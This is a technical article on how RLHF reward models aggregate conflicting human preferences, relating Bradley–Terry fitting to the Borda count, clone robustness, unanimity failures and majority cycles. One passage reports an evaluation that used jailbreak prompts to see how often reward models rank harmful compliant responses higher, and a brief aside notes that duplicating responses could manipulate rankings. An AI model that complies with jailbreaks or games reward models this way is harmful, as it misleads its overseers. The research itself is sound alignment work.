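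It would be natural to conclude that copying a response helps it, but the mechanism is less direct. Copies of b have the same effect on the ranking. One copy of b produces a tie, and two copies put a first, because they also dilute c, the rival that gives b its advantage. Copies of c help b. A response gains nothing from meeting its own copy, since that comparison is a tie. What matters is how the copies change the mix of rivals for everyone else. (Someone who wants to promote a response could exploit this deliberately.)

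Nicolaus Tideman introduced the corresponding requirement for elections, independence of clones, in 1987. He defined a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Adding or removing clones should not change whether one of them wins or, if none does, which outsider wins. Reasonable voting rules can meet this requirement, unlike independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the Borda count's failure to meet it is harder to excuse.

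*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapted the requirement to reward models. Language-model responses are rarely identical, but two may differ only in a synonym or a small change in sentence structure. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one gives the two rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than δ. The definition assumes that the observed win rates equal the population's true ones, because with noisy data a second copy would add useful evidence.

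Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard Bradley–Terry fitting with an L2 penalty fails this test. Their counterexample has three types of annotators who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The first type ranks three responses a, b, c, the second c, a, b, and the third b, c, a, with some random error in each person's choices. A majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. As average win rates, with self-comparisons counted as ties, the results are:

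| Response | Original three | After adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding a copy of c moves b from second place to first, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c. The two copies are identical, so the distance between them is zero and the standard method fails for every choice of ε. Developers could merge exact duplicates before fitting, but near-duplicates would remain.

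### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

To fix the problem, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. They treat every response as a point in a space S, with similar responses close together. The weight w(y) is the fraction of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset.

In one example, three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square. The first and last each receive a weight of 0.375, and the middle one receives 0.25. When a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy receives 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. These small changes disappear as the copy moves closer to the original.

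The weighted loss is

− sum over y and y′ of w(y) · w(y′) · P(y, y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) · sum over y of w(y) · r(y)².

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with w in place of D, and a penalty weighted in the same way. The earlier derivation carries over, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score relative to w:

weighted Borda score of y = sum over z of w(z) · P(y, z).

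If responses a, b and c from the worked example start with equal weights, adding a near-copy of response a splits that response's third of the weight between the two. Response c keeps about a third, and response b stays in first place however many copies of response a are added.

The guarantee assumes that each annotator's reward changes only gradually as a response moves through S. Formally, the rewards are Lipschitz continuous, so the difference between two responses' rewards is at most a constant K times the distance between the responses. Near-copies then have nearly equal win probabilities against every rival. With the penalty included, the difference between their fitted rewards is at most the difference between their weighted Borda scores divided by λ, so their fitted rewards are also nearly equal. Adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards of other responses because the two near-copies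 share the weight that one response had before.

Procaccia and colleagues also show that the weighted loss approximates the loss a developer would get by comparing every pair of points in S, using the nearest available response in place of any that is missing. The method therefore replaces whatever mix of responses reached the dataset with a deliberately chosen one, a uniform distribution over S, and the ranking still depends on that choice.

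The choice can be difficult to defend because it requires a way of turning text into points, a distance between the points, and a boundary for S. Halpern and colleagues describe the guarantee as relative to a fixed geometry, so developers must decide when responses count as close instead of finding duplicates. A distance based on wording might place "take this medicine" and "do not take this medicine" next to each other. Annotators would judge them very differently, so the assumption behind the guarantee would fail. The weighting also gives more weight to isolated responses. If c were a strange answer far from all the others, it could represent more than a quarter of S and so put b ahead of a, even if language models almost never produced anything like it.

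To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of annotators with the cyclic preferences from the counterexample. The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The second added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-clones of those about food. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. Under the weighted method, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. This test was closer to practice than the theorem because each description appeared in only one comparison and a neural network supplied the rewards. But the researchers simulated the annotators and chose their preferences to produce the effect. Procaccia and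 colleagues say the study provides no evidence about how common clones are in real datasets.

### How real datasets draw their pairs

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a standard setup in which developers sample both responses from the language model they are training. The draws are then independent and come from one distribution, as the Borda theorem assumes. Here D is the model's own output distribution, so an answer's score depends more on comparisons with the types of answer the model writes often than with those it writes rarely.

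Near-clones are therefore common in such data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, which appear in many paraphrases, orders and lengths. If a, b and c are three such clusters, the earlier threshold applies to them. Suppose one model gives answers of type c 20% of the time and another 30%. The same annotators' preferences would then rank a first with the first model's responses and b first with the second's. Training also changes how often a model gives each type of answer, so the mix changes again if developers later collect new comparisons from the trained model.

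One could reasonably argue that the model's own distribution is the right D, because a response's Borda score is then the probability that a random person prefers it to what the model would ordinarily have said. On this view, paraphrases should count separately because they reflect how often users would see that answer. The uniform distribution over S has no comparable interpretation for users, but it keeps the ranking from depending on how the model tends to phrase its answers. Which D is better depends on what the reward is supposed to measure, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

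Real datasets are also extremely sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. Its data covers 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. One comparison isn't enough to estimate a response's Borda score, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar responses. Its score for a response therefore depends on the mix of rivals that the whole group of similar responses faced.

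Sun and colleagues also argue that developers may get better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts, not just the same one. Their analysis assumes that every response has one true utility, which annotators perceive with error. When people have conflicting preferences, comparing across prompts would also change which other responses each response is compared with. A good answer to a difficult question might then be compared with many excellent answers to easy ones.

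Many developers construct their pairs in a way that breaks independence. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a widely used method. Developers sample N responses to a prompt, and an annotator, a reward model or another language model picks the best. The developers then record that response as preferred either to a random one of the others or to the worst. When N is 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

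Their analysis assumes a single underlying ranking, so there are no conflicting preferences to aggregate. They first consider an idealized version in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw. In that case, the fitted reward is

log(probability that the best-of-N procedure yields y ÷ probability that the model yields y),

plus a constant, and it always reproduces the true ranking. The two practical versions have no such formula, because the chosen and rejected responses come from the same set of N, but they approach their idealized counterparts as N grows. The sampling does affect the gaps. The reward difference between two responses grows with the share of the model's outputs that fall between them in quality. So when everyone agrees, the comparison distribution changes the distances between rewards but not their order. Pukdee and colleagues report experiments on synthetic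 and real preference data that support the predicted effects of N and of the distribution.

When annotators disagree, the choice of comparisons can change the order too, as the worked example shows. Suppose each of the 100 annotators sees a, b and c together and picks a favorite, and the developers record it as preferred to one of the other two, chosen at random. On average, a beats b by 30 to 15 and c by 30 to 5, and b beats c by 15 to 5. A Bradley–Terry model fits these figures exactly with strengths in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, the same ratio as the first choices, which number 60, 30 and 10. So when annotators always see the complete set, this procedure ranks responses by plurality, the voting rule that counts only first choices, and a wins.

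If the developers instead pair each annotator's favorite with that person's least favorite, the 60 people who rank a first each contribute a win for a over c, the 30 who rank b first a win for b over a, and the remaining 10 a win for c over a. The a–b comparisons then come only from people who prefer b, so b beats a by 30 to 0 even though 60% of the annotators prefer a. Since b never loses, its reward grows without limit and b comes first. If the developers collect everyone's full ranking and split it into all three pairs, as with the rankings in InstructGPT, each pair appears equally often and the Borda ranking returns.

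These reversals happen only when the people who pick the best response disagree. If one language model does all the judging, its judgments may come close to the single ranking that Pukdee and colleagues assume, and reversals would be much less likely. But the reward then reflects that model's preferences, and any disagreement among people was resolved when developers trained the model.

### How large the effect is

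There is little evidence from actual preferences. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. They divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, estimated each group's rewards for the four options, and calculated the Borda scores. Under uniform sampling, the third option ranked first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A different option ranked first when they shifted a fifth of the sampling probability among the options, a total variation distance of 0.2. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The opinions are real, but the pairwise win rates come from a fitted model of each group, and the options are survey answers rather than language-model responses.

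*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. For RLHF and DPO with the usual limit on drift from the reference policy, distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in utility, or even be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the comparison pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses pairwise preferences directly instead of fitting a reward, has a much smaller bound that holds for any distribution of pairs.

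Neither the survey calculation nor the worst-case bound shows how often reversals occur in deployed reward models. To measure that, researchers would need a dataset in which many people judge the same responses and nearly every pair appears, so that they could refit the model under different sampling schemes. They can't do this with datasets like those Sun and colleagues describe, in which each response appears in only one comparison.

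## What changes when the reward model is a trained network

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. Real datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, and if scores were independent, that comparison would provide no evidence about any other response. Developers need rewards for responses that nobody has judged, so they compute all the scores from shared parameters. As a result, a vote on one prompt also changes the rewards for responses to other prompts.

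### How votes carry over between prompts

Suppose a reward depends only on whether a response is a refusal. Developers collect 150 comparisons between a refusal and an answer, each for a different prompt. Annotators prefer the refusal in 5 of the 100 comparisons where the user asks about cooking, and in 45 of the 50 where the user asks for help building a weapon.

Refusals win 50 of the 150 comparisons, so the fitted reward scores them lower by log(100/50) ≈ 0.69 on every prompt, including the weapon prompts, where nine in ten annotators preferred the refusal. If the reward can also depend on whether the request concerns weapons, it scores refusals 2.94 lower on cooking prompts and 2.20 higher on weapon prompts, which matches the votes on both.

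The annotators in this example may all agree. The conflict arises because the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so the prompt acts as hidden context. The features a reward model can use therefore determine which votes it pools.

If each response belongs to one of a few types and the reward depends only on the type, the Borda theorem applies to types instead of responses. The fitted reward ranks the types by their average win rates, provided that both responses in every comparison are drawn independently from the same mix of types. This condition fails in practice because the mix varies by prompt. For example, a language model refuses weapon requests far more often than cooking questions.

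Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize from judged responses to new ones, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Shared parameters help with responses and prompts, but they can't make up for a sample of annotators that doesn't resemble the population.

### What a linear reward matches

The simplest restricted reward is linear. Each response y has a list of features φ₁(y), φ₂(y), and so on, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

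r(y) = θ₁ · φ₁(y) + θ₂ · φ₂(y) + …

Halpern and colleagues relate this to a common design in which developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model and fit the new layer to the comparisons. The remaining layers compute the features. Developers often train these layers as well, so the linear model with fixed features is a simplification.

The earlier derivation moved one reward at a time. Raising r(y) alone changed the loss at a rate equal to y's predicted wins minus its observed wins. Raising the weight θₖ moves every reward at once, each at the rate φₖ(y), so by the chain rule

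∂L/∂θₖ = sum over y of φₖ(y) · [predicted wins of y − observed wins of y].

At the minimum this is zero for every feature k:

sum over y of φₖ(y) · predicted wins of y = sum over y of φₖ(y) · observed wins of y.

The sums run over all the responses to all the prompts. If each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others, each sum reduces to one term. The condition then requires every response's predicted wins to equal its observed wins, and the Borda ranking follows under the same sampling assumptions as before. With fewer features, the fit matches fewer totals. If the only feature is length, the fit matches the total length of the winning responses, but a particular response may win much more or less often than the model predicts.

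Take responses a, b and c from the worked example, where 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Let their lengths be 100, 200 and 300 words, and let the reward depend only on length. The best fit subtracts about 0.49 for every additional 100 words:

| Response | Length | Observed average win rate | Predicted average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 words | 60% | 67.5% |
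| b | 200 words | 65% | 50% |
| c | 300 words | 25% | 32.5% |

The errors are 7.5, −15 and 7.5 points. They sum to zero when each is multiplied by its response's length, as the condition requires, but no individual error is zero. Response b has the highest Borda score, but the reward model ranks it second. No set of votes could put it first, because a reward that rises or falls steadily with length always ranks the response of middle length second.

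If training runs until the loss stops changing, the same condition holds for the final layer of a neural network, where φ is the features the network computes by then. Each parameter in an earlier layer adds a condition of the same form, with φₖ(y) replaced by the rate at which r(y) changes with that parameter. Developers usually stop training sooner, so these equalities are approximate at best.

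A language model's final layer typically has thousands of features, which is usually enough to produce any set of scores for a single prompt with a handful of responses. The restriction arises because tens of thousands of prompts share the same weights.

### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies this when each response's score can be set independently and all responses are compared against the same rivals. If everyone prefers y to y′, anyone who prefers y′ to some rival z also prefers y to z. So y does at least as well as y′ against every rival and has a higher Borda score.

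Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the linear reward that minimizes the loss can violate unanimity, even when other linear rewards would not. They assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features, so any one annotator's reward would respect every unanimous preference. Without this assumption, a violation could occur because no linear reward can express the shared preference, as when length is the only feature and everyone likes the response of middle length least.

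Ge and colleagues start with three responses whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit for these votes gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero. Ge and colleagues then add a copy of each response, with features changed so slightly that the fit barely changes. The copy of the third response has a little less of the first feature and a little more of the second. The majority prefers this copy to the original because they care a great deal about the second feature, and the minority prefers it because they dislike the first. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original.

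The theorem isn't specific to the Bradley–Terry loss. It covers a wide class of convex losses, including the hinge and exponential losses.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) simplify the construction to four responses and suggest thinking of the voters as principles instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a written list of principles guides the comparisons, so one voter might be "choose the more helpful response" and another "choose the less harmful one."

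The following numbers use their design, in which two thirds of the votes depend only on helpfulness and one third only on harmlessness. Annotators compare every pair of responses equally often.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average win rate | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 50 | −80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| e | 10 | −30 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

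Response f is better than g on both measures, so every vote between them favors f. A fit with free scores would tie f with e for second place, but the linear fit puts f last. Its weights are about −0.007 per point of helpfulness and −0.015 per point of harmlessness, so making a response more helpful or more harmless lowers its reward.

A reward equal to helpfulness alone would have agreed with the unanimous vote. But it would have made d's lead over g five times as large as e's, even though annotators chose d and e over g equally often. The two negative weights bring those leads closer together, to 0.86 and 0.38. Five of the six pairs involve d or e, with feature differences of up to 81 points. The pair f and g differs by only one point on each measure, so its votes count for very little in the condition for the minimum. Ranking this pair wrongly adds 0.70 to the loss for each vote, compared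 with 0.69 for a tie.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. They first show the effect with one annotator and an explicit limit on the size of the weights. The annotator cares mostly about the second feature and slightly about the first. One response is far ahead on the first feature, while two others are almost identical. Under the limit, the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes to the first feature, which separates the distant response from the other two by a wide margin but puts those two in the wrong order. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary, because when they disagree, a wide reward gap in either direction adds a large loss from those who prefer the lower-scored response.

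### Larger reward models

The failure can persist when a more flexible reward replaces the linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, using k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable bound on the parameters. For these networks, the number of responses used grows with the cube of the width.

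Each theorem fixes the size of the reward model first, then chooses a set of responses large enough to make it fail. So the theorems don't show that a large network would reverse unanimous preferences on an ordinary dataset. If the network is flexible enough to give every response in the dataset its own score, the free-score result applies to those responses. Neither result guarantees anything about responses outside the dataset, which make up most of what a reward model scores during language model training.

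Hollender and Kraiczy also look for conditions that restore unanimity. They prove that, in an idealized setting, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that never appeared in the data. The proof assumes, among other things, that the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. The four-response example is far from meeting this condition, because most of its comparisons are between a more helpful response and a more harmless one. Developers can't easily arrange such uniform comparisons when a language model generates the responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that selecting or reweighting comparisons might help.

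Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule for linear rewards instead of minimizing a loss. Their rule builds on the Copeland rule, which uses majority contests, and imposes unanimity as a constraint. The constraint is necessary because, as they also prove, any linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority contest can violate unanimity.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that a large group of annotators will rarely agree completely, although a short list of principles might. Halpern and colleagues defend unanimity as a minimal test, since every standard voting rule passes it when voters rank a fixed list of candidates. A fit that fails this test can also mishandle a 95% majority, again because the size of the feature difference affects how much a vote counts.

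### Finer representations

Developers can train a network with more features, which lets it distinguish more responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyze the effect on the training loss. They begin with the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every win probability, and split it exactly into two parts:

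excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss is the information lost when the features don't distinguish responses that people judge differently. Dong and colleagues define it as the KL divergence between the true win probabilities and their averages over all pairs of responses to a prompt that have the same features. The agreement cost is the KL divergence between those averages and the reward model's predictions. It remains even with perfect features, because a single score per response can't reproduce every pattern of votes. In the original fit to a, b and c with free scores, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is about 0.05 per comparison.

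Their example is a cycle in which two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature must score y₁ and y₃ equally, so it cannot represent the two-thirds preference for y₃ over y₁. A model that uses both features can give each response a different reward. But reward gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, while the log-odds of the votes add up to 3 · log 2, so no set of rewards fits the votes exactly. In both cases the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison, so adding the second feature only changes that loss from embedding loss to agreement cost.

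Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for the two parts that move in opposite directions as the features become finer, and conclude that a representation can be too fine as well as too coarse. But if the reward can be any function of the features, a finer representation allows every reward that a coarser one allows, so its lowest possible loss over the whole population can't be higher. An intermediate representation can be best only because of something else, such as restrictions on the reward, imperfect optimization or limited data.

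They tested the split on synthetic data and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance. In their model of repeated training, each round shifts the responses toward higher reward, and the process settles only when all remaining responses have the same reward.

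With coarse features, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks broad types of response by their average win rates, as in a Borda count. As the features separate more responses, the fit moves toward ranking them individually. The experiments measured losses, so we can't tell from them whether the fitted rewards followed either ranking.

### A synthetic test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem in 2023 with simulated annotators. Each response was a number q between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 was worth q to everyone. A response of 0.8 or above was worth 2q in half of all cases and nothing in the other half, depending on a variable hidden from the reward model.

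The average utility is q for every response, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. Under uniform sampling, the Borda score is q + 0.1 for responses with q below 0.8 and q/2 + 0.05 for the others, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at q = 0.8, where opinions begin to diverge. The response q = 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of q = 0.45.

The fitted reward closely followed the Borda score, including the drop, and differed from average utility. This confirms that a model trained on sampled comparisons can behave as the theorem predicts. However, the conditions were close to ideal because the simulation could supply as many comparisons as needed and the input was a single number, which made it easy for the reward model to give different responses different scores.

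### Context that the prompt gives away

The second test used HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected the two objectives to conflict in the pooled data, with the objective behind each comparison as the hidden context.

The original labels produced much less conflict than the researchers wanted to study. The prompts in the two sets differed so much that reward models trained on both could identify the objective from the prompt, scoring responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness.

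To hide the objective, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite objective. A harmful request could then come with a vote for the more helpful response, and nothing in the prompt indicated which objective the vote reflected. As a check, they also had GPT-3.5 label comparisons by the original objective. It agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, which they describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in Bai and colleagues' study. The conflict in this experiment is therefore partly artificial, and the labels are noisy.

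The need to relabel shows that information missing from the dataset's columns isn't necessarily hidden. Context counts as hidden only if it can't be inferred from the prompt and response. Similarly, when annotators write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, the network may be able to infer something about them from their language or interests. It could then learn different rewards for different kinds of user without receiving any identities, and those users' votes would be only partly pooled.

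### Estimating a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning, a method for detecting hidden context. It assigns each response a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution is intended to represent how the response's value varies across hidden contexts.

In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). When an annotator chooses y over y′, the loss is

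−log Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) ),

where Φ is the same function as in the probit model. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have any shape, including two separate peaks.

Two responses aren't enough to estimate a spread from anonymous votes, but with more responses, the pattern of win rates provides evidence. In the synthetic test, a response at 0.9 wins exactly half its comparisons with every response below 0.8, whether the other response is at 0.1 or 0.7. A single score can't produce such constant win rates, but a wide distribution can come close. The fitted distributions were much wider for responses above 0.8. The method treats the values of two compared responses as independent draws, even though one annotator judges both, so it can't recover which responses the same people like.

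To summarize the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers define

r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

The numerator measures how much responses differ on average, and the additional term in the denominator measures how much the value of a single response varies with the hidden context. An r² near 1 means the response explains most of the variation, while a low value suggests that hidden context matters.

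They trained these models by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the pooled data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling lowered r² in both versions, as expected if the mixed objectives act as hidden context. But 0.53 was the value for pooled data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so r² values can't be compared directly across methods. To interpret an r² value, a developer would need a comparison dataset without the suspected conflict.

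The researchers then tested whether the conflict makes a reward model favor harmful responses. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and collected 187 pairs of responses in which one chatbot, either ChatGPT or Claude, complied and the other responded safely. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

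| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

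The cautious versions rank responses by the 0.01 quantile of the estimated distribution, a value near its lower end, instead of the mean. A response that is excellent by one objective and terrible by the other then scores badly. With the categorical version, the harmful response ranked higher in 25 pairs, down from 60 when ranking by the mean. The ordinary pooled model ranked it higher in 47. Estimating distributions didn't help by itself, since both new versions did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked responses by the mean.

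Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the 25.1% figure as a consequence of Borda-style aggregation, since harmful responses that are very helpful can win many comparisons. The result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't distinguish the Borda count from other rules. The pooled model falls between the two single-objective models, as it would under almost any method of averaging them. Testing for Borda specifically would require each response's win rate against a common set of alternatives, which a dataset with one comparison per prompt doesn't contain.

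Two later experiments come closer in some respects, but neither compares a trained network's ranking with the Borda scores of responses that real annotators judged. In Procaccia and colleagues' 2025 test with descriptions of Paris, a neural network that had to pool votes by topic was sensitive to near-copies, as the Borda count is, but the annotators were simulated. Dong and colleagues used real people's opinions but measured the loss, not the ranking.

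## When the majority's choice loses

In the worked example, 60 of the 100 annotators rank response a first. It beats both b and c by 60 to 40, so it is the majority winner. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to uniformly sampled comparisons still ranks b above a. More data wouldn't change this, because the fit already uses the true win probabilities.

### Small wins and large wins

The margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A 60–40 win has a margin of 20 points, and a 90–10 win has a margin of 80. A Borda score equals one half plus half the average margin, so under uniform sampling the response with the largest total margin ranks first:

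| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| b | −20 | – | +80 | +60 |
| c | −20 | −80 | – | −100 |

A majority winner needs a positive margin, however small, in every contest. Response b loses to a, so it is not the majority winner, but its large win over c more than offsets that loss when the margins are added.

Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose a share p of annotators rank a first and b second among m responses, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. Response a gains one Borda point over b from each annotator in the first group, and b gains m − 1 points over a from each of the others, so b has the higher Borda score whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. That threshold is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten.

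A majority winner can't rank last, though. It wins more than half of its comparisons with every rival, so its Borda score is above one half, and the average Borda score over responses drawn from D is always one half. For the same reason, a response that loses every majority contest can't rank first.

### When the two rankings agree

With only two responses, the reward model always follows the majority, because the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the vote, which is positive exactly when more than half the annotators prefer the first response. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) contrasts this with what happens when many pairs share the same scores. Some public datasets contain just one pair per prompt, but a network that scores similar responses alike still combines those pairs into comparisons among more than two responses.

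The rankings also agree when a single Bradley–Terry score fits all the win probabilities exactly, because a response with a higher score beats every lower-scored response more than half the time. They agree even without the logistic curve, as long as whenever a majority prefers y to y′, y also does at least as well as y′ against every other response. The worked example fails this condition because a beats b but does much worse than b against c.

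This condition is likely to hold if people mostly agree and their remaining differences are errors. The choice between Borda and majority rule then hardly matters, but it does matter when groups of people want different things.

### Majority cycles

Sometimes there is no majority winner for the reward model to miss. Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses like this:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
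|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 35 | b | c | a |
| 25 | c | a | b |

Now 65% of annotators prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle, so any ranking by reward must contradict at least one majority.

The ranking a, b, c would contradict only one majority, the 60% who prefer c to a. The Bradley–Terry fit gives b a reward of 0, a about −0.07 and c about −0.34, so its ranking is b, a, c. That contradicts the same majority and also the 65% who prefer a to b. Response b comes first because its average win rate is 55%, compared with 52.5% for a and 42.5% for c. The fit breaks a cycle according to these averages, even when another ranking would contradict fewer majorities.

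Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result that with just three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Any such probability depends on assumptions about how people's rankings arise. A long list can also contain a cycle and still have a majority winner, since the responses in the cycle may all lose to that winner.

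### One answer per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice even though its reward-modeling step violates nearly every majority requirement that voting theorists have proposed. They attribute this to the special form of real preference data. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, though different annotators may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form cycles.

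Under this assumption every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's total win rate is the number of rivals it beat. A response that beat all the others has the most wins and ranks first. If the recorded answers form a consistent ranking, ordering the responses by wins reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward modeling satisfies Condorcet consistency (a majority winner ranks first whenever one exists) and pairwise majority consistency (if the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it).

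The proof is sound apart from one gap. It sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, which requires finite rewards, but a response that won every recorded comparison has no finite best reward. The proof therefore fails whenever there is a majority winner. Adding a small penalty to the loss fixes this and preserves the ranking by wins.

The larger problem is that when each pair gets only one answer, the "majority" in the theorem is a single vote. Suppose the developers draw a fresh random annotator for each pair in the worked example. Response a wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and response b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Response c wins both 4% of the time, and the remaining 24% of datasets contain a cycle. The theorem holds in all of these datasets, but a, the population's majority winner, is no more likely than b to win both its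 comparisons.

The cost argument for the assumption is reasonable, since a second annotator for every comparison would roughly double the bill. But Xiao and colleagues also rely on InstructGPT's procedure, in which each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. When one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, there is no disagreement to aggregate. In the worked example, a single randomly chosen annotator would put a first 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%, and the fit would copy that person's ranking.

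The Borda count returns when prompts share parameters. Suppose developers collect one vote per pair on each of 1,000 prompts, and every prompt has its own responses of types a, b and c. If the network scores responses by type, the votes combine into about 600 for a over b, 600 for a over c and 900 for b over c. The best fit ranks b first. The theorem does not cover this case because it treats the scores for each prompt as separate, although a reward model is useful mainly because its scores carry over from one prompt to another.

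So the theorem doesn't explain why RLHF works. Broad agreement among annotators on most prompts would be a simpler explanation, though Xiao and colleagues don't test it. They concede that consistency with majorities under their assumption is "largely incidental", a result of limited annotation budgets. They recommend a different procedure for developers who can afford several annotators per pair.

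### Majority-vote labels

That procedure replaces the annotators' answers on each pair with their majority vote, then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the result. Accounts of current practice differ, though they may both be right about different datasets. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already take majority votes and discard the rest of the information as noise, while Xiao and colleagues treat one label per comparison as standard.

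In the worked example, majority voting leaves three labels: a over b, a over c, and b over c. If the labels have equal weight, the fit still ranks responses by their wins, but each win now comes from a majority contest instead of an individual vote. Response a has two wins, b has one and c has none, so a comes first. Ranking by majority wins is called the Copeland rule. As long as every response has its own score, the fit always puts a majority winner first and respects unanimous preferences.

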